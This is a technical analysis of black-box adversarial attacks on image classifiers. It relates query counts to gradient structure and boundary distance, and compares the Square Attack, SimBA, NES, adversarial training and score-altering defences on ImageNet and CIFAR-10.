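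Liu and colleagues present low rank as a way to reduce the large number of queries that black-box attacks need. They draw an analogy with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes language models by training pairs of small matrices instead of the full weights. However, someone who fine-tunes a model can choose the low-rank matrices and compute gradients for them. A black-box attacker doesn't know the row space of the target's Jacobian, so its small dimension doesn't reduce the number of queries that random probing needs. Liu and colleagues' attack gets its search directions in advance from an autoencoder trained on a reference model's gradients.

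The formula also suggests another explanation for the success of SimBA, the attack that adds or subtracts one fixed direction at a time. Dohmatob and colleagues cite its success with relatively few random coordinates as part of the evidence that adversarial perturbations are abundant in low-dimensional subspaces. They are abundant there, but the results for random subspaces show that slack is enough to explain this abundance.

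### Low rank of the Hessian

Some bounds for optimisation from function values alone replace the number of dimensions with the Hessian's "effective rank", which is unrelated to shared gradients. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and it describes how the gradient changes near a point.

The two matrices enter such bounds in different places. In their analysis of a defence that disturbs the answers to an attacker's queries, Javeri and colleagues start from a standard inequality. If f is the quantity the attacker wants to lower, a step of −ηĝ changes it to at most

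f(x) − η g · ĝ + (L/2) η²‖ĝ‖²,

where L limits how fast the gradient can change. The middle term depends on how well the estimate aligns with the gradient, and the last on curvature.

Replacing L with the full Hessian H shows how its rank can matter. Let u be a vector of d independent standard normal numbers, and let the attacker move by −η(g · u)u. Up to second order, f changes on average by

−η‖g‖² + (η²/2)(‖g‖² tr H + 2gᵀHg),

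where tr H is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. If none of them is negative and the largest is L, the best step size lowers f by at least

‖g‖² / (2L(tr H/L + 2)).

The effective rank in these bounds is tr H/L, a different formula from the participation ratio. It equals d when all the eigenvalues are equal. For ImageNet inputs, the guaranteed progress per probe is thousands of times larger with an effective rank of 20 than with one of d, whatever the gradients at other images look like.

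This progress doesn't account for how far the image has moved. Most of each random step is perpendicular to the gradient, so after q steps that together reach a flat boundary, the perturbation has length about √(d/q) · r*. Setting this equal to ε gives q = d(r*/ε)² again. A low-rank Hessian allows larger steps, but the perturbation's total length is still limited to ε.

Either kind of rank can be low without the other. A ReLU network has a Hessian of zero at almost every input, even if its gradients vary in every direction from one linear piece to the next. For the opposite case, take

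f(x) = w · x + (c/2)‖x‖²,

with evenly scattered inputs for which c‖x‖ is a tenth of ‖w‖. The gradients w + cx are nearly parallel, with an effective rank of about 1.02, while the Hessian has d equal eigenvalues. There is a connection only if the Hessians at all inputs act within the same m-dimensional subspace. The gradients of a smooth function can then differ only within that subspace, so together they span at most m + 1 dimensions.

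### How many gradient signs must be right

The partial-sign experiment by Ilyas and colleagues measures slack directly. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, a single step with correct signs for a random 20% of the gradient's entries and random signs for the rest fooled the classifier on most images. The random signs cancel on average, so to first order the step had only 20% of the effect of a step with every sign correct.

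They also tried fixing the signs of the largest entries. If the derivatives follow a normal distribution, the largest 20% account for 44% of the full effect. A black-box attacker can't easily use this, because finding the largest entries also takes queries.

The formula converts these percentages into query counts. For normally distributed derivatives, the signs of an estimate with cosine ρ to the gradient achieve a fraction ρ of the full ℓ∞ effect. Achieving 20% of the effect therefore requires probing 4% of the dimensions, or about 10,700 probes for Inception v3. The NES attack averaged 1,735 queries on the images where it succeeded, which is enough for at most 8% of the effect. Many images must therefore need less accuracy than the experiment provided, at least when the attack takes several steps.

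The experiment also shows that the linear approximation overestimates how well one large step works. If Inception v3 had flat boundaries and CaffeNet's typical r* of about 0.2, getting 1% of the signs right would be enough to fool it on a typical image, and 20% should be enough on nearly all images.

### A test with SimBA

SimBA is the real attack closest to the calculation, since it probes perpendicular directions in random order. Guo, Gardner and colleagues motivate it with the idea of slack: when the boundary is close, the exact direction matters little. The attack uses only the sign of each slope. For normally distributed derivatives, T accepted steps of length 0.2 along pixel axes reach a flat boundary when

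0.2 T √(2/(πd)) = r*.

With CaffeNet's r*, this gives about 500 steps and a perturbation of length 4.5. The attack needs 1.4 to 1.5 queries per step, so the total should be about 700 queries. On a ResNet-50, the measured median was 944 queries and the average length was 3.98. The agreement is good, given that the boundary distance comes from a different network and the calculation includes no assumption about shared directions.

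The same calculation overestimates the gain from smooth patterns. Because SimBA's step size is fixed, the number of steps should fall by a factor of the square root of the concentration. The C&W experiment of Guo, Frank and Weinberger suggested that the 2,352 lowest-frequency directions capture about 40% of the gradient's squared length, which would cut the number of steps by a factor of five. The median number of queries fell by a factor of only 1.6, which, taken literally, corresponds to a captured share of about 4%.

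The estimate of 40% is probably too high, because it assumes the C&W attack found perturbations close to the smallest possible. The attack's unrestricted perturbations had a root mean square length of about 2.0, half the average length of SimBA's. If r* were that large, SimBA's few hundred random pixel values would have to capture a quarter of the gradient's squared length, but a random set of that size captures only about 0.3%.

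Guo, Frank and Weinberger also added random noise from subspaces of different sizes to 1,000 ImageNet images. A random vector from a k-dimensional subspace has a typical cosine of √(s/k) with the gradient, where s is the share of the gradient's squared norm in that subspace, so noise works best where s/k is highest. The success rate peaked when they kept about the lowest eighth of the frequencies along each axis and was lowest for noise from the whole space. This supports the idea that the gradient is concentrated in smooth directions, although the size of the effect remains uncertain.

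### Success without estimating gradients

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, dispensed with slopes altogether. Their score-based attack works as follows under an ℓ∞ budget:

1. Add vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each colour value shifted up or down by ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position and set the perturbation inside it to +ε or −ε, with one random sign per colour channel.
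3. Submit the new image, and keep the change if it reduces the correct class's lead over its strongest rival.
4. Repeat from step 2 with squares that become smaller over time.

Each attempt takes one query, and the attacker uses the scores only to decide whether the image has improved. On 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 0.05, the attack took a median of 24 queries on Inception v3, 11 on ResNet-50 and 1 on VGG-16. The median of 1 means that the random stripes, chosen without knowledge of the image or the model, already fooled VGG-16 on at least half of the images.

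A first-order calculation explains why comparisons are enough. Suppose the attacker divides the d pixel values at random into q groups, assigns each value a random sign, and then keeps or reverses all the signs in each group, whichever lowers the lead. If the derivatives are normally distributed, the resulting perturbation has √(q/d) of the full ℓ∞ effect, the same fraction as a perturbation that uses the signs of a gradient estimated from q probes. The number of groups needed is therefore d(r∞/ε)², where r∞ is the smallest successful ℓ∞ perturbation.

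For such derivatives, r∞ is about 1.25r*/√d, so the number becomes

(π/2)(r*/ε)²,

which doesn't contain d at all. If CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks have similar values of r*, the same ℓ∞ budget should require a similar number of queries for both. This could explain why Javeri and colleagues found nearly equal averages for the Square Attack on the two datasets.

Another prediction is that the number of queries grows with the inverse square of the budget ε, so reducing ε from 0.05 to 4/255 should multiply it by about 10. In tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues, the mean increased from 31 to 424 on VGG-16 (a factor of 14), from 73 to 652 on ResNet-50 (a factor of 9) and from 197 to 1,013 on Inception v3 (a factor of 5). The Inception v3 factor is probably too low, because the mean excludes the 5.4% of images on which the attack did not succeed within 10,000 queries at the smaller budget.

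Their theoretical guarantee doesn't assume that gradients have low rank either. Under the guarantee, random search on a smooth function eventually reaches a point where the gradient is small, provided that each update has some average alignment with every direction. For evenly random directions, the required number of steps grows in proportion to d. Curvature appears in a separate term, as in the inequality above. The guarantee doesn't cover the actual attack, because a checkerboard pattern is perpendicular to every two-by-two square of a single sign, which breaks the alignment condition. A small gradient also doesn't mean that the image is misclassified.

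### Structured and unstructured searches

Andriushchenko and colleagues also ran versions of their attack with some or all of the spatial structure removed. These controls show how well random search works by itself. All the results below are for ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05.

| Pixels changed at each step | Signs | Starting perturbation | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | independent | random | 393 | 132 |
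| Scattered at random | independent | vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered at random | one per colour channel | vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | independent | vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | one per colour channel | random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | one per colour channel | vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

The version in the first row uses no knowledge of images or networks, yet it typically needs about 1,100 times fewer queries than measuring a full gradient. Squares and stripes together reduce the median query count by another factor of 12 and the mean by a factor of 5.

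Equal signs help because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar derivatives. If all derivatives in a square of side h are the same, equal signs have h times the typical effect of independent signs. This gain comes from the gradient's concentration in smooth patterns, though the attacker can move the squares freely, unlike the fixed tiles of earlier attacks.

Squares with independent signs needed fewer than half as many queries as scattered pixels with independent signs, which is harder to explain. To first order, the scattered pixels should do at least as well, because they sample the gradient more evenly. Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that convolutional filters respond more strongly to compact changes, but the gradient already includes any linear effect of the filters. The difference therefore seems to come from the network's nonlinear response.

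Under an ℓ2 budget of 5, the attack uses patches made of two parts with opposite signs. Giving each pixel in a patch a random sign instead raised the median number of queries from 170 to 324, although the patches were still localised. With CaffeNet's r*, the formula predicts 251 queries using measured slopes and 394 using signs alone, again close to the result for the less structured random-sign search.

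The formula is less accurate for the RGF attack of Wang and colleagues. With an ℓ2 budget of 12.27, it predicts about 42 queries, but the unrestricted attack took a median of 358. Practical attacks use small steps and repeat their measurements, so the formula is better at predicting how the number of queries scales than how many a particular attack will need.

Random subspaces are the cleanest test of the concentration factor. For them, k/s averages d, so the predicted number of queries is the same for every k, as long as the subspace is large enough to contain a successful perturbation. This fits the control by Wang and colleagues, in which using the span of noise images saved no queries. It also explains the plateau that Yan and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 for random subspaces of more than 500 dimensions.

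### Where the formula fails

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the number of probes a restricted search needs depends on more than k and s. Godfrey and colleagues found that when an attacker controls k random pixel values, success depends on ε · k/d. Combining this with the error of the estimate gives (d²/k)(r∞/ε)² probes, d/k times as many as an unrestricted search needs. Under an ℓ2 budget, the same restriction would not change the number of probes. Large tiles avoid the increase under ℓ∞ because every pixel can still move by the full ε.

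The systematic tests by Fawzi and colleagues support the flat-boundary prediction only for perturbations up to about ten times r*. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 allows ImageNet perturbations of length up to 19, nearly 100 times CaffeNet's r*. Over that distance the boundary may curve away from the image, which would make the attack harder than predicted, or towards it, which would make the attack easier.

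Noise in the scores makes concentration more valuable. The slope along a random probe is typically ‖g‖√(s/k), which is tiny when k = d and s = 1. If the noise is much larger than the slopes, the squared cosine of the estimate is proportional to q(s/k)², so the number of probes needed grows as (k/s)². The smooth subspace in the worked example would then reduce the number of probes by a factor of 256 instead of 16. A defence that adds noise to the scores is therefore weaker against an attacker with a good subspace.

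If the gradient stays constant, dividing q probes among many steps gives the same final cosine as using them all at once. On a real network, the gradient changes as the image changes. Successive gradients in the NES attack had a cosine of about 0.9. If the changes at different steps were unrelated, the cosine between the first gradient and the current one would fall below one half after seven steps. Old measurements then become much less useful, but following the changing gradient can also lead to a closer part of the boundary.

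A targeted attack must reach the region of a particular class, which is usually much farther away than the nearest boundary. On Inception v3 with ε = 0.05, the Square Attack needed a mean of 197 queries when untargeted and 4,584 when targeted. By the inverse-square rule, this would correspond to about five times the distance. The route to the region also matters more. Andriushchenko and colleagues had to replace a loss that measures the lead over the strongest rival class with one that includes all the classes, probably because the strongest rival kept changing and successive updates cancelled each other out.

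In a label-only attack, the predicted class gives no information about slopes until the image is at a boundary. There, each label gives only the sign of a slope, which by itself would raise the number of probes by a factor of π/2. With CaffeNet's r* and a perturbation length of 6, that comes to fewer than 300 probes. In the comparison by Guo, Gardner and colleagues, label-only attacks averaged between 30,000 and 123,407 queries for perturbations of length 6 to 7. Most of these queries must come from other parts of the search, such as finding the boundary by repeated trial and estimating new gradients along it.

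## Gradients and query costs of adversarially trained models

Adversarial training can change both the distance to the decision boundary and the concentration of the gradient, so comparing adversarially trained models with ordinary ones might show which affects the number of queries more. In a CIFAR-10 benchmark, an adversarially trained network's boundary was about 15 times further away than an ordinary network's, which is enough to explain why random probing works much worse on it. It is less clear whether the gradients of such models share more or fewer directions across images, because most studies look at one image at a time.

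### Training on perturbed images

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training instead lowers the average of

max L(x + r) over all perturbations r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε.

Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so a few steps of PGD approximate it. The training algorithm then updates the weights using the perturbed images and their correct labels. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports that this takes eight passes through the network per batch of images with three PGD steps, compared with two for standard training. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In the paper's comparison of public ImageNet models, an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 76.4% and an adversarially trained one reached 64.0%.

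### Smaller gradients

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues computed loss gradients at 10,000 ImageNet validation images and measured their ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute derivatives. To first order, this norm determines how much an ℓ∞ perturbation of a given size can raise the loss. Its mean was 3,013 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 57 for the adversarially trained one. For Swin-B, a vision transformer, the means were 3,892 and 37.

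A smaller loss gradient doesn't necessarily mean a more distant decision boundary. Dividing all class scores by ten makes their gradients ten times smaller but leaves every prediction unchanged. The distance to the boundary is roughly the gap between the two leading scores divided by the length of that gap's gradient.

On the ordinary ResNet-50, for example, a ten-step PGD attack failed on 0.25% of the images. The mean gradient norm was 0.03 on these images, compared with 3,021 on the others. AutoAttack fooled the network on every image, so the decision boundary was within the allowed perturbation even where PGD failed, but the gradients there were too small to guide PGD effectively.

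Penalising the gradient norm during training can produce a robust model. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin-B on unaltered images only, with a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient. Its accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 was 51.6%, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training. With the same penalty, a ResNet-50 with ReLU units reached only 6.8%, but replacing these with smooth GELU units raised its accuracy to 30.0%. The gradient at an image probably predicts the loss at nearby points better when the units are smooth.

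### The link to the Jacobian's singular values

*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) shows that training against the ℓ2 perturbation that changes the class scores most is the same as penalising σ₁, the largest singular value of the network's Jacobian J, at each image. This holds when the perturbed image stays within the region around the original where the ReLU network is linear. In that region, a perturbation r changes the scores by exactly Jr, so the largest change from a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε has length εσ₁. PGD finds the perturbation that causes this change in much the same way as the power method finds a leading singular vector, by multiplying repeatedly by J and its transpose.

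The theorem also covers other pairs of norms, but it holds only when the whole ball of allowed perturbations lies inside one linear region, PGD takes infinitely large steps before projecting back onto the ball, and the attack maximises the change in the scores instead of the usual classification loss.

Roth and colleagues found that the equivalence holds approximately in practice. On CIFAR-10, a seven-layer convolutional network trained with the singular-value penalty was as robust as an adversarially trained one. Both methods also considerably reduced the singular values of the last hidden layer's Jacobian, computed at 200 test images. The two networks stayed close to linear for perturbations up to the size used in training, which makes the flat-boundary calculation more plausible for them than for ordinary models, at least within that distance.

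However, the penalty applies to each image separately and doesn't depend on the direction of the leading singular vector. Dividing a linear classifier's weight vector by ten also divides σ₁ by ten at every image, but the gradients still have an effective rank of one. Lowering σ₁ can even flatten the spectrum at a single image. If the singular values fall from 10, 1 and 1 to 2, 1 and 1, the participation ratio of their squares rises from 1.04 to 2. Neither calculation shows whether the gradients at different images become more alike.

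### Image-like gradients and shared directions

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reports that the gradients of adversarially trained networks follow edges and other visible features of the image, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found similar patterns in classifiers made robust by randomised smoothing instead of adversarial training (*Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*). *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautions that such claims rest mostly on visual inspection.

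Later work measured this pattern. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues correlated the size of the loss gradient at each pixel with the strength of the edge there, both on a logarithmic scale. The average correlation was −0.44 for an ordinary Swin-B and +0.57 for an adversarially trained one. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared gradients on CIFAR-10 with an estimate of the direction in which images become more probable. The similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level and then fell.

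The direction of the gradient also seems to affect robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) found in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* that training a network to have image-like gradients makes it more robust. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin-B to align its class-score gradients with a map of the image's edges, without penalising gradient length. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.0%, compared with zero after ordinary training.

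A gradient that follows the edges of its own image need not resemble the gradient at another image. Suppose that each gradient is nonzero only on a tenth of the pixel values, at random positions and with random signs. The mean squared cosine between two such gradients is 1/d, so their effective rank is d, the same as for noise spread over the whole image. The edge maps used in training, however, have no negative values, so any two have a positive cosine. If their values were independent and exponentially distributed, the cosine would be about 1/2, and gradients that matched the maps exactly would have an effective rank of about 4. The published correlations ignore the signs of the gradients, so they can't distinguish these cases.

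Frequencies are more relevant to an attacker because they define the same subspace for every image. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) plotted the Fourier transforms of the gradients of three ordinary ImageNet networks and their adversarially trained counterparts. The ordinary networks responded fairly evenly across most frequencies but hardly at all to the very lowest, while the adversarially trained ones responded mainly to the very lowest. If this pattern holds, a subspace of very smooth patterns should capture a larger share of the squared length of an adversarially trained network's gradients.

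Gradients could vary in many directions even if a fixed subspace captured a large share of their squared length. If a fixed k-dimensional subspace has a captured share of s, the effective rank is at most k/s². For example, if the 2,352 lowest-frequency directions held 80% of the squared length of a robust ImageNet model's gradients, the effective rank could be as high as 3,675.

Gupta and colleagues still provide the most direct comparison across images. They found that singular values decay more slowly for an adversarially trained MNIST network, which suggests that its gradients share fewer directions. But this result covers only one small dataset, and the frequency plots suggest that smooth patterns matter more on ImageNet. The dimensions of robust networks' class regions don't resolve this.

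### Boundary distance on CIFAR-10

The evidence on boundary distance is better. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) attacked eight public CIFAR-10 models and searched for the smallest ℓ∞ budget at which each attack succeeds on each image. The table gives the median budgets for the basic iterative method (BIM), which has full access to the model and is very similar to PGD, and for NES, a score-based attack limited to 20,000 queries. The random self-ensemble adds noise inside the network and averages the resulting predictions.

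| Model | Median distance, BIM | Median distance, NES | NES distance divided by BIM distance | Accuracy at 8/255, BIM | Accuracy at 8/255, NES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-56 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 2.0 | 0% | 0% |
| PGD adversarial training | 0.030 | 0.048 | 1.6 | 48.3% | 65.5% |
| TRADES adversarial training | 0.037 | 0.055 | 1.5 | 56.8% | 66.7% |
| Random self-ensemble | 0.018 | 0.293 | 16 | 23.5% | 79.7% |

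In the BIM column, the boundary is about 15 times further away for the PGD adversarially trained network than for the ordinary one. Under the inverse-square rule, doubling the boundary distance quadruples the number of queries, so the adversarially trained network should require about 225 times as many. Because the distances are rounded to three decimals, this ratio could be anywhere from about 140 to 410. At a budget of 8/255, the formula for random probing gives about 12 queries for a typical image on the ordinary network and 2,800 on the adversarially trained one. The second figure is close to CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions because the budget barely exceeds the distance to the boundary, so the attacker needs to measure nearly all of the gradient.

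These were public models and may differ in more than their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. The distances are also only upper bounds, because BIM may miss a closer boundary. Andriushchenko and colleagues found a large error of this kind on an MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. With an ℓ2 budget of 2, the network kept 59.8% accuracy against PGD with 100 restarts, but only 16.7% against the Square Attack.

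### Counting failed attacks

Zheng and colleagues report that attacks on adversarially trained ImageNet models took about as many queries as attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50, but succeeded much less often. They take this as a sign that adversarial training resists attacks in a different way from defences that slow them down. However, averages over successful attacks can hide a large increase in the number of queries needed, because they leave out the images that now require too many.

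For instance, suppose four images take 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries on an ordinary model, and the attacker stops at 10,000. All four attacks succeed, with a mean of about 2,800 queries. If the boundary of a robust model is ten times further away, the same images take 100 times as many queries. Only the first two attacks succeed, so the reported mean merely doubles, to 5,500.

The same bias affects comparisons between attacks. Under an ℓ2 budget, the Square Attack took a mean of 616 queries on a ResNet-50, but this included hard images on which its competitors failed. When Andriushchenko and colleagues counted only the images on which all three attacks succeeded, the mean fell to 287. This correction works less well for comparing two models, since it keeps only the images on which the robust model is weakest. Safer measures are a median that counts every failure as exceeding the query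 limit, and a curve of success rate against number of queries, which Dong and colleagues recommend and plot for their models.

On an adversarially trained model, many images have no adversarial perturbation within the perturbation budget, so attacks on them would fail even with more queries. An attack with full access to the model gives a rough count of the images that can be attacked. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, and BIM reduced this by 39 percentage points at a budget of 8/255. NES reduced it by only 22 points within 20,000 queries, or 56% of BIM's reduction, whereas it reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to zero. The robust network is therefore harder for NES even on images that can be attacked.

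Other black-box attacks came closer to BIM. 𝒩ATTACK, which learns a probability distribution of perturbations likely to work, reduced the PGD-trained network's accuracy by 38.7 points with the same query limit. With up to 50 runs of 20,000 queries per image, the Square Attack reduced an adversarially trained MNIST network's accuracy to 88.25%, compared with 88.13% for the best known white-box attack. With enough queries, the lack of a gradient hardly limits a black-box attacker, whose main constraint is the decision boundary.

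### Separating distance from concentration

According to the query formula, an attacker with q queries and a k-dimensional subspace of captured share s can succeed once the budget reaches

ε = r* √(k/(sq)).

Dividing this by r* removes the boundary distance and leaves a measure of how well the subspace suits the model. The fourth column of the table is the closest published equivalent, with BIM's distance in place of r*. For NES, which probes in all dimensions, k/s is d for every model, so the ratio should be the same regardless of training. It was 2.0 for the ordinary network and 1.6 and 1.5 for the adversarially trained ones. Because of rounding, the ordinary network's ratio could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 3.0, so the difference may not be real. The greater boundary distance is therefore enough to explain why NES needs larger perturbations on the robust networks.

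Zheng and colleagues made a similar comparison within a single model, so the training was the same for all images. They sorted ImageNet images by the number of queries that attacks on a ResNet-50 needed. Some images were hard for every attack, and these lay far from the boundary in plots of the surrounding decision regions. The plots show only a two-dimensional slice of input space through each image, so they don't give the distance to the nearest boundary.

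None of this shows whether the robust models' gradients are more concentrated, because an attack that probes in all dimensions gains nothing from concentration. Concentration could have a large effect on an attack that uses a good subspace. Suppose that adversarial training doubles r* and also raises the share of the gradient captured by a subspace of smooth patterns from 0.25 to 0.75. An unrestricted attack would then need four times as many queries, but an attack in the subspace would need only a third more.

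One could measure this by running the same attack on both models, with and without the subspace. Within each model, the ratio of the two query counts depends on the concentration and not on the boundary distance. Both runs would have to use the same images and a budget large enough for the restricted attack to succeed. The benchmarks by Dong and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues can't replace this test because the attacks they compare differ in many other ways.

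The choice of subspace also matters. The autoencoder of Liu and colleagues helped less on two adversarially trained ImageNet networks than on most undefended ones, but this may be because it was trained on gradients from a different kind of model. Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial examples rarely transfer between ordinary and adversarially trained networks, but transfer much better between two adversarially trained ones. An attacker targeting an adversarially trained network would therefore do better to take the directions from another adversarially trained network.

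### Defences that change only the scores

Some defences make black-box attacks harder without moving the decision boundary. The defence of Javeri and colleagues leaves the classifier unchanged and alters only the probabilities it returns. For each query, it looks for probabilities that are close to the true ones but would give the attacker a misleading gradient, and it always keeps the same top class. Because the classifier and its predicted classes don't change, the boundary distance and the effective rank of the true gradients stay the same.

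On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and a limit of 1,000 queries, this defence reduced the success rate of the Square Attack from 99.4% to 30.7%. The average number of queries per successful attack also fell, from 112 to 11, because the attack now succeeded almost only on the easiest images. If each failure counts as 1,000 queries, the average rises from 118 to 696, which still underestimates the queries needed to succeed because failed attacks were stopped at the limit.

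The misleading gradient explains only part of the effect. During Square Attacks on ten CIFAR-10 images, the gradient direction implied by the altered scores differed from the true one by an average of 25 to 28 degrees. To first order, following a direction 27 degrees away from the gradient should raise the number of queries by a factor of only about 1.26 (1/cos² 27°). Javeri and colleagues argue that the attack also accepts harmful changes and rejects useful ones, and that these errors accumulate. By their theorem, at least 15% of these decisions are wrong at this angle when the random steps are very small. The altered scores may also create points from which no small change appears to help.

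Two attacks adapted to defences that alter only the output probabilities did no better on a vision transformer than the ordinary Square Attack, which succeeded on 33.8% of images. But a label-only attack ignores these probabilities, so it would receive the same answers as from the undefended model. Adversarial training does not have this weakness, because it changes the predicted classes themselves.

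The random self-ensemble, a random defence, had a median BIM distance of 0.018, nine times that of the ordinary network, so part of its robustness is real. But NES needed perturbations 16 times larger than BIM did, probably because noise in the scores corrupted its gradient estimates. 𝒩ATTACK had a median distance of only 0.031 on the same model. A benchmark that used only NES would have ranked the random self-ensemble above both adversarially trained networks, although it was less robust than either under BIM.

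Attacks that backpropagate through the model can also overestimate its robustness. JPEG compression of the input is not differentiable, so BIM had to approximate the gradient, and it found adversarial examples at a median distance of 0.008, compared with 0.001 for NES. An MNIST network trained with logit squeezing, which keeps the class scores small, had 70.6% accuracy after one run of PGD, 5.0% after 10,000 restarts, and 2.6% after a single run of the Square Attack. The best estimate of r* for a defended model is therefore the smallest perturbation that any attack finds, whether or not the attack uses gradients.
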